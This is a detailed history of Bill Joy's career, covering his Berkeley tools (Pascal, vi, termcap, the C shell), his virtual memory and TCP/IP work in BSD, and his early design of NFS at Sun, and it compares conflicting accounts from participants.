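# Bill Joy's career: Berkeley Unix, Sun Microsystems and clean-technology investing

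## The first Berkeley tools: Pascal, vi and the C shell, 1975 to 1979

Bill Joy (born 1954) is an American programmer and investor who wrote much of Berkeley Unix, the version of the Unix operating system that brought the internet's protocols to many universities in the 1980s. He earned a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Michigan in 1975 and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, the same year. He earned a master's degree there in 1979 and stayed until 1982, when he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He left Sun in 2003. From 1997 he co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, which advised the White House on computing research, and in April 2000 he published a much-discussed essay in *Wired* on the dangers of new technology. He became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, according to the Computer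 History Museum, and invested in clean technology there. He later became principal and chief scientist at Water Street Capital, according to the Berggruen Institute's short profile *Bill Joy*.

### Unix and a university short of computers

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing Unix in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. By the mid-1970s it ran on the PDP-11, a 16-bit minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation that a university department could just about afford. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business, so the company licensed Unix to universities for a nominal fee. Universities received a tape of the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit to change a program, but AT&T offered no support. Mike Cole, who brought Unix to Queen Mary College in London in 1973, recalls in Coulouris's *Bits of History* that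 people at Cambridge would not contemplate a system that its supplier did not support. A department with capable graduate students could manage without support, because the students could repair and improve the system themselves.

Bob Fabry, a professor at Berkeley, heard Thompson and Ritchie give their first Unix paper in November 1973 and wanted a copy of the system. According to *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick 1999), the tape arrived in January 1974 and was installed on a PDP-11/45 that computer science shared with mathematics and statistics. Unix ran for eight hours a day, in a slot that changed daily. When the system crashed, Thompson phoned a student in the machine room to put the handset in the 300-baud modem, then debugged the system from New Jersey.

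Kirk McKusick, who later worked on the system alongside Joy, writes that Berkeley otherwise had only large mainframes doing batch work, in which users hand in a program and come back later for the printout. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), Joy recalled that the university had no large computing system, because a state budget crisis had cut the money for its old Control Data machine. But the machine was still there. Eric Allman, an undergraduate at the time, told Salus (2005), in *The Daemon, the GNU, and the Penguin*, that his operating systems course was just then moving from it to Unix. Berkeley did lack a big interactive computer like the PDP-10s at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie.

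Joy had used better facilities at Michigan, which had written its own time-sharing system. He had a job in the computer centre there, working out why other people's programs had failed, and it gave him far more machine time than the $30 or so that a class allowed. He applied to five graduate schools and chose a teaching assistantship at Berkeley over a research post at Caltech. Berkeley students looked after the department's minicomputer themselves, he told the museum, whereas only a few people at Michigan could alter the software on the central computer.

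Joy, Thompson and a new PDP-11/70 all arrived at the department in the autumn of 1975. Thompson, one of the two people who had written Unix, was spending a sabbatical year at his old university. He, Jeff Schriebman and Bob Kridle got Version 6 of Unix running on the new machine. Joy could learn the system from Thompson during his first year.

### The Pascal system and the first tapes

Thompson had with him a hobby project, a simple interpreter for Pascal, a language that many universities used for teaching. Joy complained that students could not understand its error messages. He and another new graduate student, Chuck Haley, set out to fix it, with a little summer money from the department. Joy later placed that summer in 1976 or 1977, but McKusick told Salus that he had found Joy already working on Pascal in the spring of 1976.

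The hard part of such a job is error recovery. A translator loses its place in the grammar when a semicolon is missing, and if it simply carries on, it will report further errors that do not exist. A better one makes a plausible repair, such as supplying the semicolon, reports the change to the student and continues, so that one run finds most of the real mistakes. Needing fewer runs mattered when a whole department shared one computer. McKusick credits the error recovery, along with fast translation and execution, for making Berkeley Pascal the students' system of choice. Susan Graham of the Berkeley faculty also worked on it, and Joy listed her as an author.

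Other universities asked for copies, and Joy responded with the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. At this stage it was a reel of tape holding the Pascal system and, in an obscure subdirectory, a text editor named ex. It was an add-on for sites that already had Unix from AT&T. Berkeley's INGRES database group had been mailing out its own tapes since the autumn of 1974, and it sent several hundred over six years.

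People who were there, and those who interviewed them, disagree about when Joy sent the first BSD tape, how many more he sent and what he charged.

| Account | First tape | Copies | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKusick | Early 1977 | About 30 over the next year | Free |
| Salus | Early 1978, with a licence letter of 9 March 1978 | About 30 | "Free", in quotation marks |
| Joy, to the Computer History Museum | Not stated | "Hundreds" | $50, of which the tape cost $10 |

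The letter is the strongest evidence. Joy wrote it to Tom Ferrin at the university's San Francisco campus, and Ferrin signed the one-page licence four days later. The letter doesn't rule out an earlier tape, but the version of ex in the first distribution is dated 1 February 1978, which fits Salus's chronology better than McKusick's. McKusick may have been thinking of when Joy began to assemble the package.

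Joy recalled a fund of perhaps $10,000 from the $40 margin on each tape. That implies about 250 sales, which looks high, since McKusick's figures for the first two distributions total about 105. Joy was probably counting later tapes as well. The price is easier to reconcile, because the software could be free and still carry a $50 handling charge.

McKusick dates the second distribution, 2BSD, to mid-1978 and says nearly 75 tapes went out over the following year. Lunduke's *The True History of vi* dates the release to May 1979, so Joy may have started the update in 1978 and finished it the next spring. User complaints had led to a sturdier Pascal system, which Joy's group had also split into two passes so that it would fit on the smaller PDP-11/34. The tape also held vi, a set of terminal descriptions and the C shell. Joy still put the distributions together and answered the telephone himself.

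### From ed to vi

Unix came with an editor called ed, which suited teletypes, which print on paper. To correct a word, the user selected a line, typed a command such as `s/teh/the/` and reprinted the line to see the result. Ed never displayed the file as a page. When Berkeley replaced its teletypes with ADM-3 screen terminals, Joy and Haley found this frustrating.

In the autumn of 1975, George Coulouris at Queen Mary College in London extended ed into an editor that displayed the current line and let the user change it in place, key by key. To do so, he put the terminal into "raw" mode, in which Unix passes each keystroke to the program at once instead of waiting for a complete line. Thompson saw it on a visit and said he felt no need for editors of that kind. Coulouris named the editor em, for "editor for mortals".

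Coulouris brought em to Berkeley in the summer of 1976 and showed it to Joy, the "fairly frenzied" student at the next terminal. The systems staff liked the editor but feared that waking a program for every keystroke would overload the processor. Coulouris then went to the East Coast for a week or so. When he returned, Joy had gone a long way towards turning the code into ex, and the new editor was running on the department's service machines.

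Joy told *Unix Review* in 1984 that he and Haley had passed the program back and forth, with Haley working at night and each fixing what the other had broken. They first produced en, which was ed with some of em's features, and then ex. Coulouris regards his own code as the starting point, whereas O'Reilly's *Author and History* traces ex to the Version 6 ed. Because em was itself an extension of ed, ex derives from Thompson's code in both accounts.

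The next terminal, the ADM-3A, let a program move the cursor to any position on the screen, and Joy used this feature to add a full-screen mode to ex. Users entered that mode with the command `visual`, which they could shorten to `vi`. Joy told the museum that he had adapted ideas from an editor that Vaughan Pratt had written at MIT, and he told *Unix Review* that many others came from a manual for Bravo, an editor at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

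vi has two modes. In insert mode, whatever the user types goes into the file. In command mode the same keys are commands: `x` deletes a character, `w` moves forward a word, `i` starts inserting. The ESC key ends an insertion and returns the user to command mode. An ADM-3A had few special keys, so letters had to do double duty. Its H, J, K and L keys carried arrows, which is why those letters move the cursor in vi.

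The commands combine by a simple grammar, which Joy and Horton, in *An Introduction to Display Editing with Vi*, present as the main reason that vi is easy to remember. An operator says what to do, and a motion says how far:

- `dw` deletes (`d`) from the cursor to the start of the next word (`w`).
- `c}` changes (`c`) the text from the cursor to the end of the paragraph (`}`), which means that vi removes it and enters insert mode for the replacement.
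- `d3w` deletes three words.
- `!}sort` sends the text as far as the end of the paragraph through the Unix `sort` program and puts the sorted lines in its place.

A user who learns five operators and twenty motions therefore has a hundred commands. But users must remember which mode the editor is in, and beginners regularly type text that vi interprets as commands. Coulouris still thinks his London group's modeless editors were better. His group could reprogram its terminals to provide extra editing keys, but vi was meant for whatever terminal a university owned, and Joy could not assume that it could be reprogrammed. Joy admitted in 1984 that doing without modes had never occurred to him.

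Berkeley itself owned a mixture of terminals, because it never had the money to replace them all at once, and each make used different codes to clear the screen or move the cursor. Joy did not want to write separate screen-updating code for every model. He wrote one small interpreter and gave it a description of each terminal to work from. The file of descriptions became termcap, short for "terminal capabilities". A cut-down entry for the ADM-3A looks like this:

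```
adm3a:co#80:li#24:cl=^Z:cm=\E=%+ %+ :up=^K:nd=^L:
```

The terminal has 80 columns and 24 lines, and Control-Z clears it. The `cm` field specifies that vi moves the cursor by sending ESC, an equals sign, the row and the column, with 32 added to each number to make it a printable character. To reach row 5, column 10, counting from zero, vi sends ESC, `=`, `%` and `*`. Supporting a new terminal meant writing a new line of text, with no change to the editor. Joy and Horton's manual lists codes for seventeen models, six "dumb" and eleven "intelligent". The intelligent ones could insert and delete text on their own screens.

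### Thirty characters a second

Joy wrote much of vi at home over a 300-baud modem. Each character takes about ten bits, including the bits that mark its start and end, so the modem carried about 30 characters a second. A full screen of 24 lines by 80 characters is 1,920 characters, while an ADM-3A cursor jump takes only the four characters in the example above.

| Line speed | Characters per second | Full screen | Eight lines | Cursor jump |
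|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 baud | 30 | 64 s | 21 s | 0.13 s |
| 1200 baud | 120 | 16 s | 5 s | 0.03 s |
| 9600 baud | 960 | 2 s | 0.7 s | 0.004 s |

These are worst cases, since few lines of text fill all 80 columns. Even so, an editor that redrew the whole screen after every edit would have been useless at 300 baud, but one that only moved the cursor and changed a few characters was bearable.

Much of vi's behaviour follows from this. On connections slower than 1200 baud, it starts with a window of eight lines, according to ex-vi's *Nitty-gritty details*, a chapter of the manual. On a dumb terminal, text inserted mid-line seems to overwrite what was there until the user presses ESC. A deleted line leaves an `@` in its place, because closing a gap near the top of the screen would mean repainting nearly everything below it. At 300 baud that could take a minute, while blanking one line takes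 less than three seconds. FreeBSD's *Special topics*, another chapter, explains that putting a 3 before a search command makes vi draw only three lines around each match, which takes eight seconds.

The department's own terminal rooms ran at 9600 baud, as Coulouris remembers them, so users on campus had less need of all this. The MIT programmers who wrote Emacs, the rival editor, had fast lines and a large PDP-10, and Joy thought this explained most of the difference between the two programs. "vi was written for a world that doesn't exist anymore", he told *Linux Magazine* in 1999.

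By his own account, Joy took months to write vi, not a weekend as a popular story has it. In the same 1999 interview, which Lunduke quotes, he said that it had been "really hard to do" and that he "stayed up all night for a few months". The work on the full-screen mode seems to have lasted from June to October 1977. Coulouris's account of Joy's progress in a single week may have contributed to the weekend story, but it describes work in 1976 on the forerunner of ex.

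According to one rumour, Joy wrote a version of vi without modes and with several buffers, then lost the source code. Luis Fernandes asked him about it by email in 1997. *Vi Mythology* prints Joy's reply that the rumour was "pretty much correct" and that a tape drive had failed, losing a few weeks' work that he never went back to. In 1984, however, Joy had described the lost version as having multiple windows and had said that modelessness was never his idea, so although the loss was real, the lost version probably still had modes.

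After the loss Joy returned to the previous version, finished the manual and stopped working on vi. Mary Ann Horton, who then published as Mark Horton, took over in 1979. Horton added macros and support for arrow and function keys, and O'Reilly credits Horton with much of the work of making vi run on many terminals and Unix systems. In an electronic bulletin board post, *How to put comments in nroff/tro (actually about vi)*, Ngai (1984) concluded from Joy's interview that Horton was responsible for much of vi's success. That was one reader's reaction, but it fairly corrects accounts that mention only Joy. A former Berkeley undergraduate recalls in *vi forever!* that a classmate, Ken Arnold, took out vi's screen-handling code and cleaned it up as curses, a library that other programs could use, mainly because he wanted it for games.

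vi also spread inside Bell Labs, somewhat wastefully. In the extracts that Unangst (2019), in *Interview with Bill Joy*, reproduces, Joy complains that 92 people there were maintaining their own copies, each taking up expensive memory. He had not known that AT&T was putting vi into its commercial Unix, System V, and found out well after the release.

### The C shell

A shell is the program that reads a user's typed commands and starts other programs. The Version 6 Unix shell was sparse, and Joy wrote the C shell, or csh, to make long terminal sessions less tedious. Short biographies such as Faces of Open Source's *Bill Joy* name him as its creator. He wrote the main program, but Michael Ubell, Eric Allman and Mike O'Brien contributed ideas or code. Jim Kulp devised job control at a research institute in Austria, and in 1980 Joy built it into 4BSD, a later Berkeley release for the larger VAX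 computer.

csh kept a history of recent commands, so that a user could repeat or edit one instead of retyping it. It had aliases, short names for longer commands: after `alias ll 'ls -l'`, typing `ll` gives a detailed file listing. Its control structures looked like C, the language of Unix itself, so a programmer could write `if ($n > 3) then`, where the Bourne shell, AT&T's replacement for the Version 6 shell, wanted `if test $n -gt 3`. Job control let a user suspend a program, do something else and come back to it. It needed support in the kernel, the core of the operating system, as well as in the shell.

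A programmer whose first attempt to compile a program has failed might use several of these together:

```
% cc -o report report.c tables.c
% vi report.c
  (correct the mistake, save, press Control-Z)
% !cc
% fg
```

Control-Z suspends vi without closing it. `!cc` repeats the most recent command that began with "cc", which takes three keystrokes instead of thirty. If the compiler finds another mistake, `fg` brings vi back with the file still open.

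Users also write scripts, which are files of shell commands, and csh has a poor reputation for this. Tom Christiansen, a prominent Perl programmer, set out the case in *Csh Programming Considered Harmful*, an essay he circulated in the 1990s. A Unix program has two output channels, one for results and one for error messages. The Bourne shell can send the errors alone to a file with `2>errors`. csh has no direct way to do this, and the usual workaround is to run the command inside parentheses, redirect its results there and capture what is left. Christiansen also objected that a csh script cannot pipe the output of a whole loop into another program, can catch a keyboard interrupt but not other signals, and has erratic rules for quotation marks. He thought the C-like syntax made matters worse because it attracted programmers to a language that would fail them later.

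Christiansen was right about scripts, and few experienced Unix programmers now disagree. The best defence of Joy is that he was improving on the Version 6 shell, which had only rudimentary programming features, and that the Bourne shell did not reach most universities until AT&T released Version 7 in 1979. Csh's strengths were also in interactive use, where the faults Christiansen listed seldom matter. But this defence does not excuse the burden of having two incompatible languages. Even the vi manual has to give separate instructions for setting the terminal type, `setenv TERM 2621` for csh and `TERM=2621` followed by `export TERM` for the standard shell.

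The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems includes vi, and nearly every Linux and Apple computer has some version of it, usually Vim, a later and much larger program with the same command grammar. Joy's own code was derived from AT&T's editor ed, so nobody could distribute it without an AT&T licence until the terms eased in 2002. By then the free BSD systems had adopted nvi, which Keith Bostic wrote at Berkeley to behave as much like the original as possible. Joy's version survives in some commercial Unixes and in the ex-vi project.

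POSIX does not include csh. People now use it mostly as tcsh, an extended version that FreeBSD installs under both names, though FreeBSD stopped making it the administrator's default shell in 2023. Its interactive features are more widely used than csh itself. bash and zsh, the usual shells on Linux and Apple's computers, take their scripting language from the Bourne shell but accept `!cc`, aliases and Control-Z much as csh did in 1980.

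## Berkeley Unix and its networking code, 1978 to 1982

Berkeley's add-on tapes grew into an operating system because one professor's program was too big for the department's computers. The professor, Richard Fateman, worked on Macsyma, which does algebra with symbols instead of numbers. Macsyma had been developed on a PDP-10, and a program on the department's PDP-11s could address only 64 kilobytes. Early in 1978 Fateman began looking for a machine that could address more memory. He and thirteen colleagues applied to the National Science Foundation and used its grant and some departmental money to buy a VAX-11/780, Digital's new 32-bit computer.

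### Virtual memory

Bell Labs supplied 32/V, a version of Unix that John Reiser and Tom London had adapted to the VAX. It used the VAX much like a large PDP-11, loading each program into memory whole and swapping whole programs out to disk when memory ran short, so no program could be larger than physical memory. McKusick says the department's VAX had 1 megabyte at first, which was too little for Macsyma. Babaoglu and Joy (1981), in *Converting a Swap-Based System to do Paging*, give half a megabyte. They wrote within three years of the purchase and ran their later tests with 1 megabyte, so the department had probably added memory by then.

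Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the computer has. The system divides the program into pages, which were 512 bytes each on the VAX, and keeps a table of where each page is. When the program refers to a page that is on disk, the hardware interrupts it with a "page fault", the kernel reads the page into memory, and the program resumes. A 3-megabyte program can run in half a megabyte of memory, with a sixth of its pages loaded, as long as it seldom uses the others.

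The kernel also has to decide which page to throw out when memory is full. A good choice is one that no program has used for a while. Many computers had a "reference bit" for each page, which the hardware set whenever a program touched that page, but the VAX had none. Ozalp Babaoglu, a graduate student in Domenico Ferrari's group, found a way to do the same job in software:

1. A pointer moves in a circle through the pages in memory. The kernel marks each page it passes as invalid, but leaves the contents where they are.
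2. If a program then touches that page, a page fault occurs. The kernel sees that the page is still in memory, marks it valid again and lets the program continue without reading the disk.
3. If the page is still marked invalid when the pointer comes round again, no program has used it for a whole revolution, and the kernel can reuse the space.

Each of these false faults took about 250 microseconds of processor time. Babaoglu and Joy limited the pointer to about 300 pages a second so that false faults took at most 75 milliseconds of each second. VMS, Digital's own operating system for the VAX, avoided the problem by giving each program a fixed quota of memory. Babaoglu and Joy thought fixed quotas were a poor fit for Unix, whose users ran many programs of very different sizes at once.

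Babaoglu had nearly finished a first version when he asked Joy to help him understand the kernel. Joy helped fit the new code into 32/V and debug it. They also had to change how Unix started programs. The shell made a complete copy of itself, which the new program then overwrote. This was slow once programs could be large and only partly in memory, and the shell accounted for over 80 percent of all such copying. Babaoglu and Joy added a "virtual fork", in which the new process uses the shell's memory until the new program is ready to load. They rejected copy-on-write, a more general method that shares pages until one process changes them, because it would have required many more changes to Unix and delayed a usable system.

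McKusick remembers this work as a Christmas project. He writes that for several weeks users were sometimes on 32/V and sometimes on the new system, which often crashed. By his account, most of the bugs were gone by January 1979. Babaoglu and Joy say they began in late spring 1979 and put the system into production that September. Joy also told the Computer History Museum that the job had taken a summer. The dates Babaoglu and Joy gave in 1981 are more reliable, since McKusick was writing twenty years after the event.

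Joy moved his editors, the C shell and many smaller programs to the VAX, while Peter Kessler and McKusick moved the Pascal system. In December 1979 Joy began shipping the result as 3BSD, a complete operating system.

### The DARPA contract

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had built the ARPANET to connect its main research centres. By 1979 many of the centres' computers were wearing out, and the biggest cost of replacing them was moving the research software to new machines. The centres also had trouble sharing programs. Joy recalled that even the universities with PDP-10s had each written their own operating system. DARPA's researchers' needs were too varied for a single make of computer, and the agency did not want to depend on one manufacturer, so it decided to standardise on an operating system instead. It chose Unix because it had already proved portable.

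Digital's VMS was the obvious alternative for the VAX. Duane Adams, who administered the contract for DARPA, says in Salon's interview-based history *BSD Unix* that the agency preferred Berkeley Unix partly because researchers could get its source code. Fabry remembered pressure from DARPA's contractors, nearly all of whom were telling the agency that they already used Berkeley Unix and liked it best.

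Fabry wrote a proposal in the autumn of 1979. Some who heard it doubted that Berkeley could deliver a working system, but the release of 3BSD convinced most of them. DARPA gave Berkeley an 18-month contract from April 1980, and Fabry set up the Computer Systems Research Group (CSRG) to carry it out. He needed someone to lead the programming. Joy had just passed his doctoral qualifying examination, and Fabry assumed that he would want to finish the degree, but Joy telephoned him at home one night in early March and asked for the job. Joy told the museum that he was still trying to finish his thesis when Sun's founders approached him.

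Digital did not welcome the project. By Joy's count, the company had about 25 operating systems for the PDP-11 and had decided on only one for the VAX. Digital published little about the hardware, so Joy's group bought and read the VMS source code on microfiche. Joy and Bob Kridle also wrote a memo called "How to Buy a VAX". They advised readers to order the cheapest configuration, sell the peripherals Digital made them take and install other companies' equipment, which could halve the price.

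### Kashtan's benchmarks

David Kashtan of the Stanford Research Institute compared Unix with VMS on the VAX and found Unix much slower at some tasks. McKusick places this criticism after the release of 4BSD in October 1980. But Babaoglu and Joy date Kashtan's memorandum to February 1980, so he must have tested an earlier system.

Kashtan's test programs accessed large amounts of virtual memory, sometimes in order and sometimes at random. Unix fetched one page at a time, by then 1,024 bytes, and waited 25 to 30 milliseconds for the disk each time. It could read at most about 40 kilobytes a second this way, from disks whose peak rate was 1 megabyte a second. VMS read and wrote neighbouring pages in clusters. Fetching eight pages after a single wait would bring in about six times as much data in the same time.

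The Berkeley system was changed to fetch several adjacent pages at each fault, but a performance gap between the two operating systems remained because the kernel added the extra pages to the circle of pages in use. The pointer then had to process each one even if the program never touched it. Babaoglu and Joy report that the kernel was changed to put these pages near the end of the queue of free memory instead. If a program didn't reclaim a page within a few seconds, the kernel reused the space. After this change, the two systems performed about equally on the tests.

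McKusick writes that Joy had a rebuttal ready "within weeks", and Joy's paper is dated April 1980. The kernel tuning took longer. Bostic, McKusick and Karels say in *Berkeley UNIX Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow* (1992) that Joy spent several months on it, and the improvements reached most users in 4.1BSD in June 1981.

Kashtan's demanding tests suited his institute's work. According to a later comparison in AUUGN, an Australian Unix newsletter, the institute had bought its VAX to work with huge images and data files. The later tests concentrated on ordinary time-sharing, with many short commands and small files. Unix generally matched VMS in these tests and was well ahead in a few.

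McKusick's figures show how the system spread:

| Release | Date | Main additions | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3BSD | December 1979 | Virtual memory | Nearly 100 |
| 4BSD | October 1980 | Job control, automatic rebooting, larger disk blocks | Nearly 150, on about 500 machines |
| 4.1BSD | June 1981 | Faster kernel, automatic hardware configuration | About 400 |
| 4.2BSD | August 1983 | TCP/IP, faster file system | Over 1,000 site licences in 18 months |

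Each 4BSD licence covered a whole institution, so one copy could run on several machines. DARPA then renewed the contract for two years with almost five times the money, half of it for Unix. For 4.2BSD, the most widely used of the four releases, McKusick wrote the new file system and Joy worked on communication between programs. Sam Leffler joined Joy in the autumn of 1981. In late spring 1982 Joy announced that he was going to Sun, and he divided that summer between Berkeley and Sun. He left before 4.2BSD was finished, and Leffler took charge. Leffler finished the networking, wrote new facilities for signals between programs, updated the manuals and tracked down bugs for another year. To meet DARPA's deadline, the group shelved some of the original plan, including the most elaborate parts of Joy's communication design.

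### Who wrote the TCP/IP code?

The best-known part of 4.2BSD was its implementation of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. IP carries packets of data from one network to another. TCP numbers the data, waits for the other computer to acknowledge it and resends whatever gets lost. DARPA wanted its sites to switch to these protocols on 1 January 1983. It had hired Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that developed the ARPANET, to write a reference version for Berkeley's 4BSD. BBN had a design ready in January 1981, according to *BBN TCP Vax-Unix*, a historical note on the code.

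The most famous version of what happened next comes from John Gage, a friend of Joy's who later worked at Sun. Gage told Salon that BBN had a big contract but its software did not work, while Joy's did. At a meeting in Washington, somebody asked Joy, a graduate student in a T-shirt, how he had done it. Joy replied, "It's very simple — you read the protocol and write the code."

Rob Gurwitz, who wrote BBN's version, denies both parts of the story. He says he attended all the DARPA steering committee meetings on TCP/IP in that period and never heard Joy make the remark. He also says his code worked and that several DARPA sites used it for years. He had written it for the ARPANET's long-distance lines, which carried 56 kilobits a second, while Joy was aiming at fast networks within a campus.

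In McKusick's less dramatic account, Gurwitz gave Berkeley an early implementation of TCP/IP, which Joy integrated into the system and tuned. Joy and Leffler then reorganised the networking software so that it could also handle other protocols.

Joy told the museum in 2011 that Berkeley had started with BBN's code. Dave Boggs of Xerox had provided cards for an early Ethernet, a local network that ran at 3 megabits a second. BBN's code ran no faster on it than on a slow telephone line, and it used all the VAX's processor time. "We ended up having to rewrite the code", Joy said. Many people then believed TCP/IP was inherently slow, but Joy thought the rewrite had shown that the implementations were at fault.

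Gurwitz, McKusick, Joy and Gage all agree that BBN had its own implementation and that Joy was responsible for a different one in Berkeley Unix. The first three also agree that Joy worked with BBN's help or from its code, and that he wanted his version to be fast. Only Gage says Joy started from the published protocol.

Surviving records of changes to the source code support Joy's account. Ruizendaal (2026), in *Craig Partridge on BBN vs BSD TCP/IP*, concludes from them that Joy began with parts of BBN's code and changed it so quickly that only a few traces remained. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Early Unix networking* dates the directory that held the code to August 1981, about when BBN sent its second tape. Joy's code and BBN's also had a mistake in common: both were off by one in handling "urgent" data, a rarely used feature of TCP. Copying is the likelier explanation,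 though two programmers could have made the same mistake separately.

The rewrite was still substantial. BBN meant its code to be a model for several operating systems, so its programmers kept it separate from the rest of the kernel and divided it into many small routines. They ran it as a separate process, which had to wait for the processor. A 1,000-byte packet takes about 143 milliseconds to cross a 56-kilobit line, so a wait of a few milliseconds hardly matters there. On a 3-megabit Ethernet the same packet takes less than 3 milliseconds, and the wait can be longer than the transmission. Berkeley's code ran from software interrupts, which handle a packet almost at once. Joy also put most of the processing into one large routine, probably because the VAX's C compiler produced slow calls between routines.

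Ruizendaal adds that Berkeley's contract did not include writing a TCP/IP implementation. Gage was therefore right that Joy replaced code that DARPA had paid BBN to write. But Gage was wrong that BBN's code did not work and that Joy wrote his own from the specification. Nobody else has confirmed the remark at the meeting.

### The comparison for DARPA

The dispute peaked in 1985, three years after Joy left. Berkeley was about to release 4.3BSD when BBN complained to DARPA that the group was still using a much-altered prototype instead of BBN's finished code. DARPA told Berkeley to replace its version with BBN's. The CSRG offered to put both on the tape and let each site choose.

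Bob Walsh, who had maintained the code at BBN, defended it in *BBN networking code in 4.3BSD* (1985). He wrote that standard programs such as telnet and ftp worked with it unchanged, and that a site could switch between the two versions by editing one line of a configuration file. Some internet sites already preferred BBN's code because it was more reliable over satellite links. He expected many other users not to notice which version they had.

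DARPA decided that two versions would create compatibility problems and asked Mike Muuss, of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, to compare them. After a month he reported that Berkeley's code was more efficient and that BBN's handled congestion better. Congestion, which occurs when computers send more packets than a link can carry, was a familiar problem on the slow lines for which BBN had designed its software. DARPA let Berkeley keep its own code because it was more reliable: it passed every test, while BBN's crashed the system under some kinds of stress.

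This account comes from McKusick, who worked on the winning side, but he also reports the point in BBN's favour, which makes the rest easier to believe. The result is only weak evidence about Joy's own programming, because McKusick and Mike Karels had spent two years improving the code by then.

### How much came from outside?

Joy has played down the idea that Berkeley Unix was a model for today's open-source projects, to which programmers all over the world contribute. "Almost no fixes came in from anywhere else," he told Salon, and most of what did arrive "was not that great". The reason he gave the museum was that networks were too slow to send even a few megabytes of code.

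Leffler and McKusick agree that about 90 percent of outside contributions fell below Berkeley's standard, but they insist that significant parts of the system came from elsewhere. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Sam Leffler* (2004), Leffler says the small group at Berkeley closely reviewed the code people sent in and added whatever was useful. Nobody outside could change the master copy.

The releases support Leffler and McKusick's account. Job control was Jim Kulp's work. Robert Elz, in Australia, contributed the automatic configuration in 4.1BSD and the disk quotas in 4.2BSD, and BBN supplied the starting point for TCP/IP. Joy may well be right about small corrections, especially before 1982, but he leaves out some of the system's main features. Gurwitz, who had more reason than most to resent Joy, told Salon that Joy's particular genius was integrating the work of many contributors.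 McKusick thought Joy's code was ugly and unmaintainable, but estimated that he himself would have needed ten years to do what Joy did in one. In 1986 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Joy its Grace Murray Hopper Award, a prize for young computer professionals, for his work on Berkeley Unix.

### Free release and the AT&T lawsuit

Until 1989 every recipient of BSD needed an AT&T source licence. That June Berkeley released the networking code separately, on terms that let anyone copy, change or sell it, and in 1991 it did the same with most of the rest. An AT&T subsidiary, Unix System Laboratories, sued a company selling a system based on the 1991 release, and then sued the university. They settled in January 1994. Berkeley removed three of the 18,000 files and added the subsidiary's copyright notice to about 70 others, which remained free to copy. The CSRG closed after a final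 release in 1995. FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD descend from its code, and Apple's macOS contains a good deal of it.

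## Sun Microsystems: SPARC, Java and Jini, 1982 to 2003

Sun grew out of a circuit board that Andy Bechtolsheim, a graduate student, designed for the Stanford University Network, whose initials became the company's name. He built it around Motorola's 68000 microprocessor, using parts that anyone could buy. Other companies could license the design, and *Sunrise* (Engel, 2026) lists Silicon Graphics and Cisco among those that built their first products on it. Bechtolsheim started Sun in February 1982 with Vinod Khosla, who became chief executive, and Scott McNealy, who ran manufacturing.

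They planned to sell workstations, powerful computers for one engineer or scientist. Raj Reddy and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had set a target of a megabyte of memory, a screen of a million pixels and a million instructions a second, ideally for no more than $10,000. A typical IBM PC had an eighth of that memory, a quarter of the pixels and a third of the speed. A million instructions a second was roughly the speed of the VAX-11/780 that Joy's whole department had shared.

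The three founders had nobody to take charge of software. Bechtolsheim knew Joy, and so did his adviser Vaughan Pratt, whose text editor at MIT had given Joy ideas for vi. Joy told the Computer History Museum that when the founders came to Berkeley, they looked so young that he had them wait in a corner of his office for the senior people to arrive. He then showed them his six minicomputers, switched one off and started pulling out its boards, which impressed Bechtolsheim.

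Joy's group at Berkeley was sending out hundreds of tapes a year at $300 each and had the budget to hire more programmers. But it had no offices for them, and the surrounding city left the campus no room to expand. He concluded that the work no longer fitted in a university. Sun paid him about $2,000 a month, less than he had been earning.

Joy joined Sun as its sixteenth employee about six months after the company started, but the other founders gave him full status as a co-founder. By his own account he worked part-time at both Berkeley and Sun from February to July 1982, so the later arrival date is probably when he moved to Sun full-time, leaving 4.2BSD unfinished.

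### NFS and Solaris

Joy said in 2011 that he had chosen not to run Unix at Sun because he did not want to "tower over" the Unix group. He became a chip architect soon after he arrived. By contrast, the Computer History Museum's short biography credits him with major contributions to the Solaris operating system, the SPARC processor and Java. Schwartz, in *Sun at 25*, adds Jini and NFS, Sun's network file system.

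NFS lets a program use files on another computer as if they were on its own disk. A workstation reads a remote file in three steps:

1. It "mounts" a directory from the server, attaching it at some point in its own tree of directories. The server returns a file handle, a code that identifies the directory.
2. When a program opens a file there, the workstation sends the directory's handle and the file's name. The server returns a handle for the file.
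3. To read, the workstation sends the file's handle, a starting position and a length, for example 4,096 bytes from position 8,192. The server returns the data.

Each request contains all the information the server needs to carry it out, and the server keeps no record of which workstations have files open. If the server crashes, the workstation repeats its request until it gets an answer. The workstation cannot distinguish a server that has restarted from a slow one.

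This design has drawbacks. A server must write data to disk before it replies, because a workstation that has received a reply will not send the data again. Sandberg, in *The Sun Network Filesystem*, measured 250 kilobytes a second for reading and only 60 for writing. Some requests are also unsafe to repeat. If a server deletes a file and its reply gets lost, the workstation sends the request again and gets an error because the file is already gone. Servers later dealt with this by storing their recent replies.

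According to Sandberg's acknowledgements, which are the best evidence of who did the work, Bob Lyon led the group, Tom Lyon designed the protocol, and Sandberg wrote the NFS file system. Steve Kleiman built a new interface in the kernel "from Bill Joy's original design". The interface let the kernel handle local disks, PC floppies and remote servers with the same set of operations, and it slowed the kernel by about 2 percent at worst.

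Joy's part went beyond that interface. *NFS Version 3 Design and Implementation*, by Pawlowski, Juszczak and colleagues, lists two internal notes he wrote in January 1984, two months before programming began. One set out the principles of the protocol, including the memory of recent replies, five years before Juszczak published a paper on the technique. The other covered the implementation and compared it with Sun's earlier system for sharing disks. Joy therefore did much of the design, and others turned it into a protocol and a product. His recollection of leaving Unix is slightly oversimplified, since he was still designing kernel software almost two years after he joined Sun.

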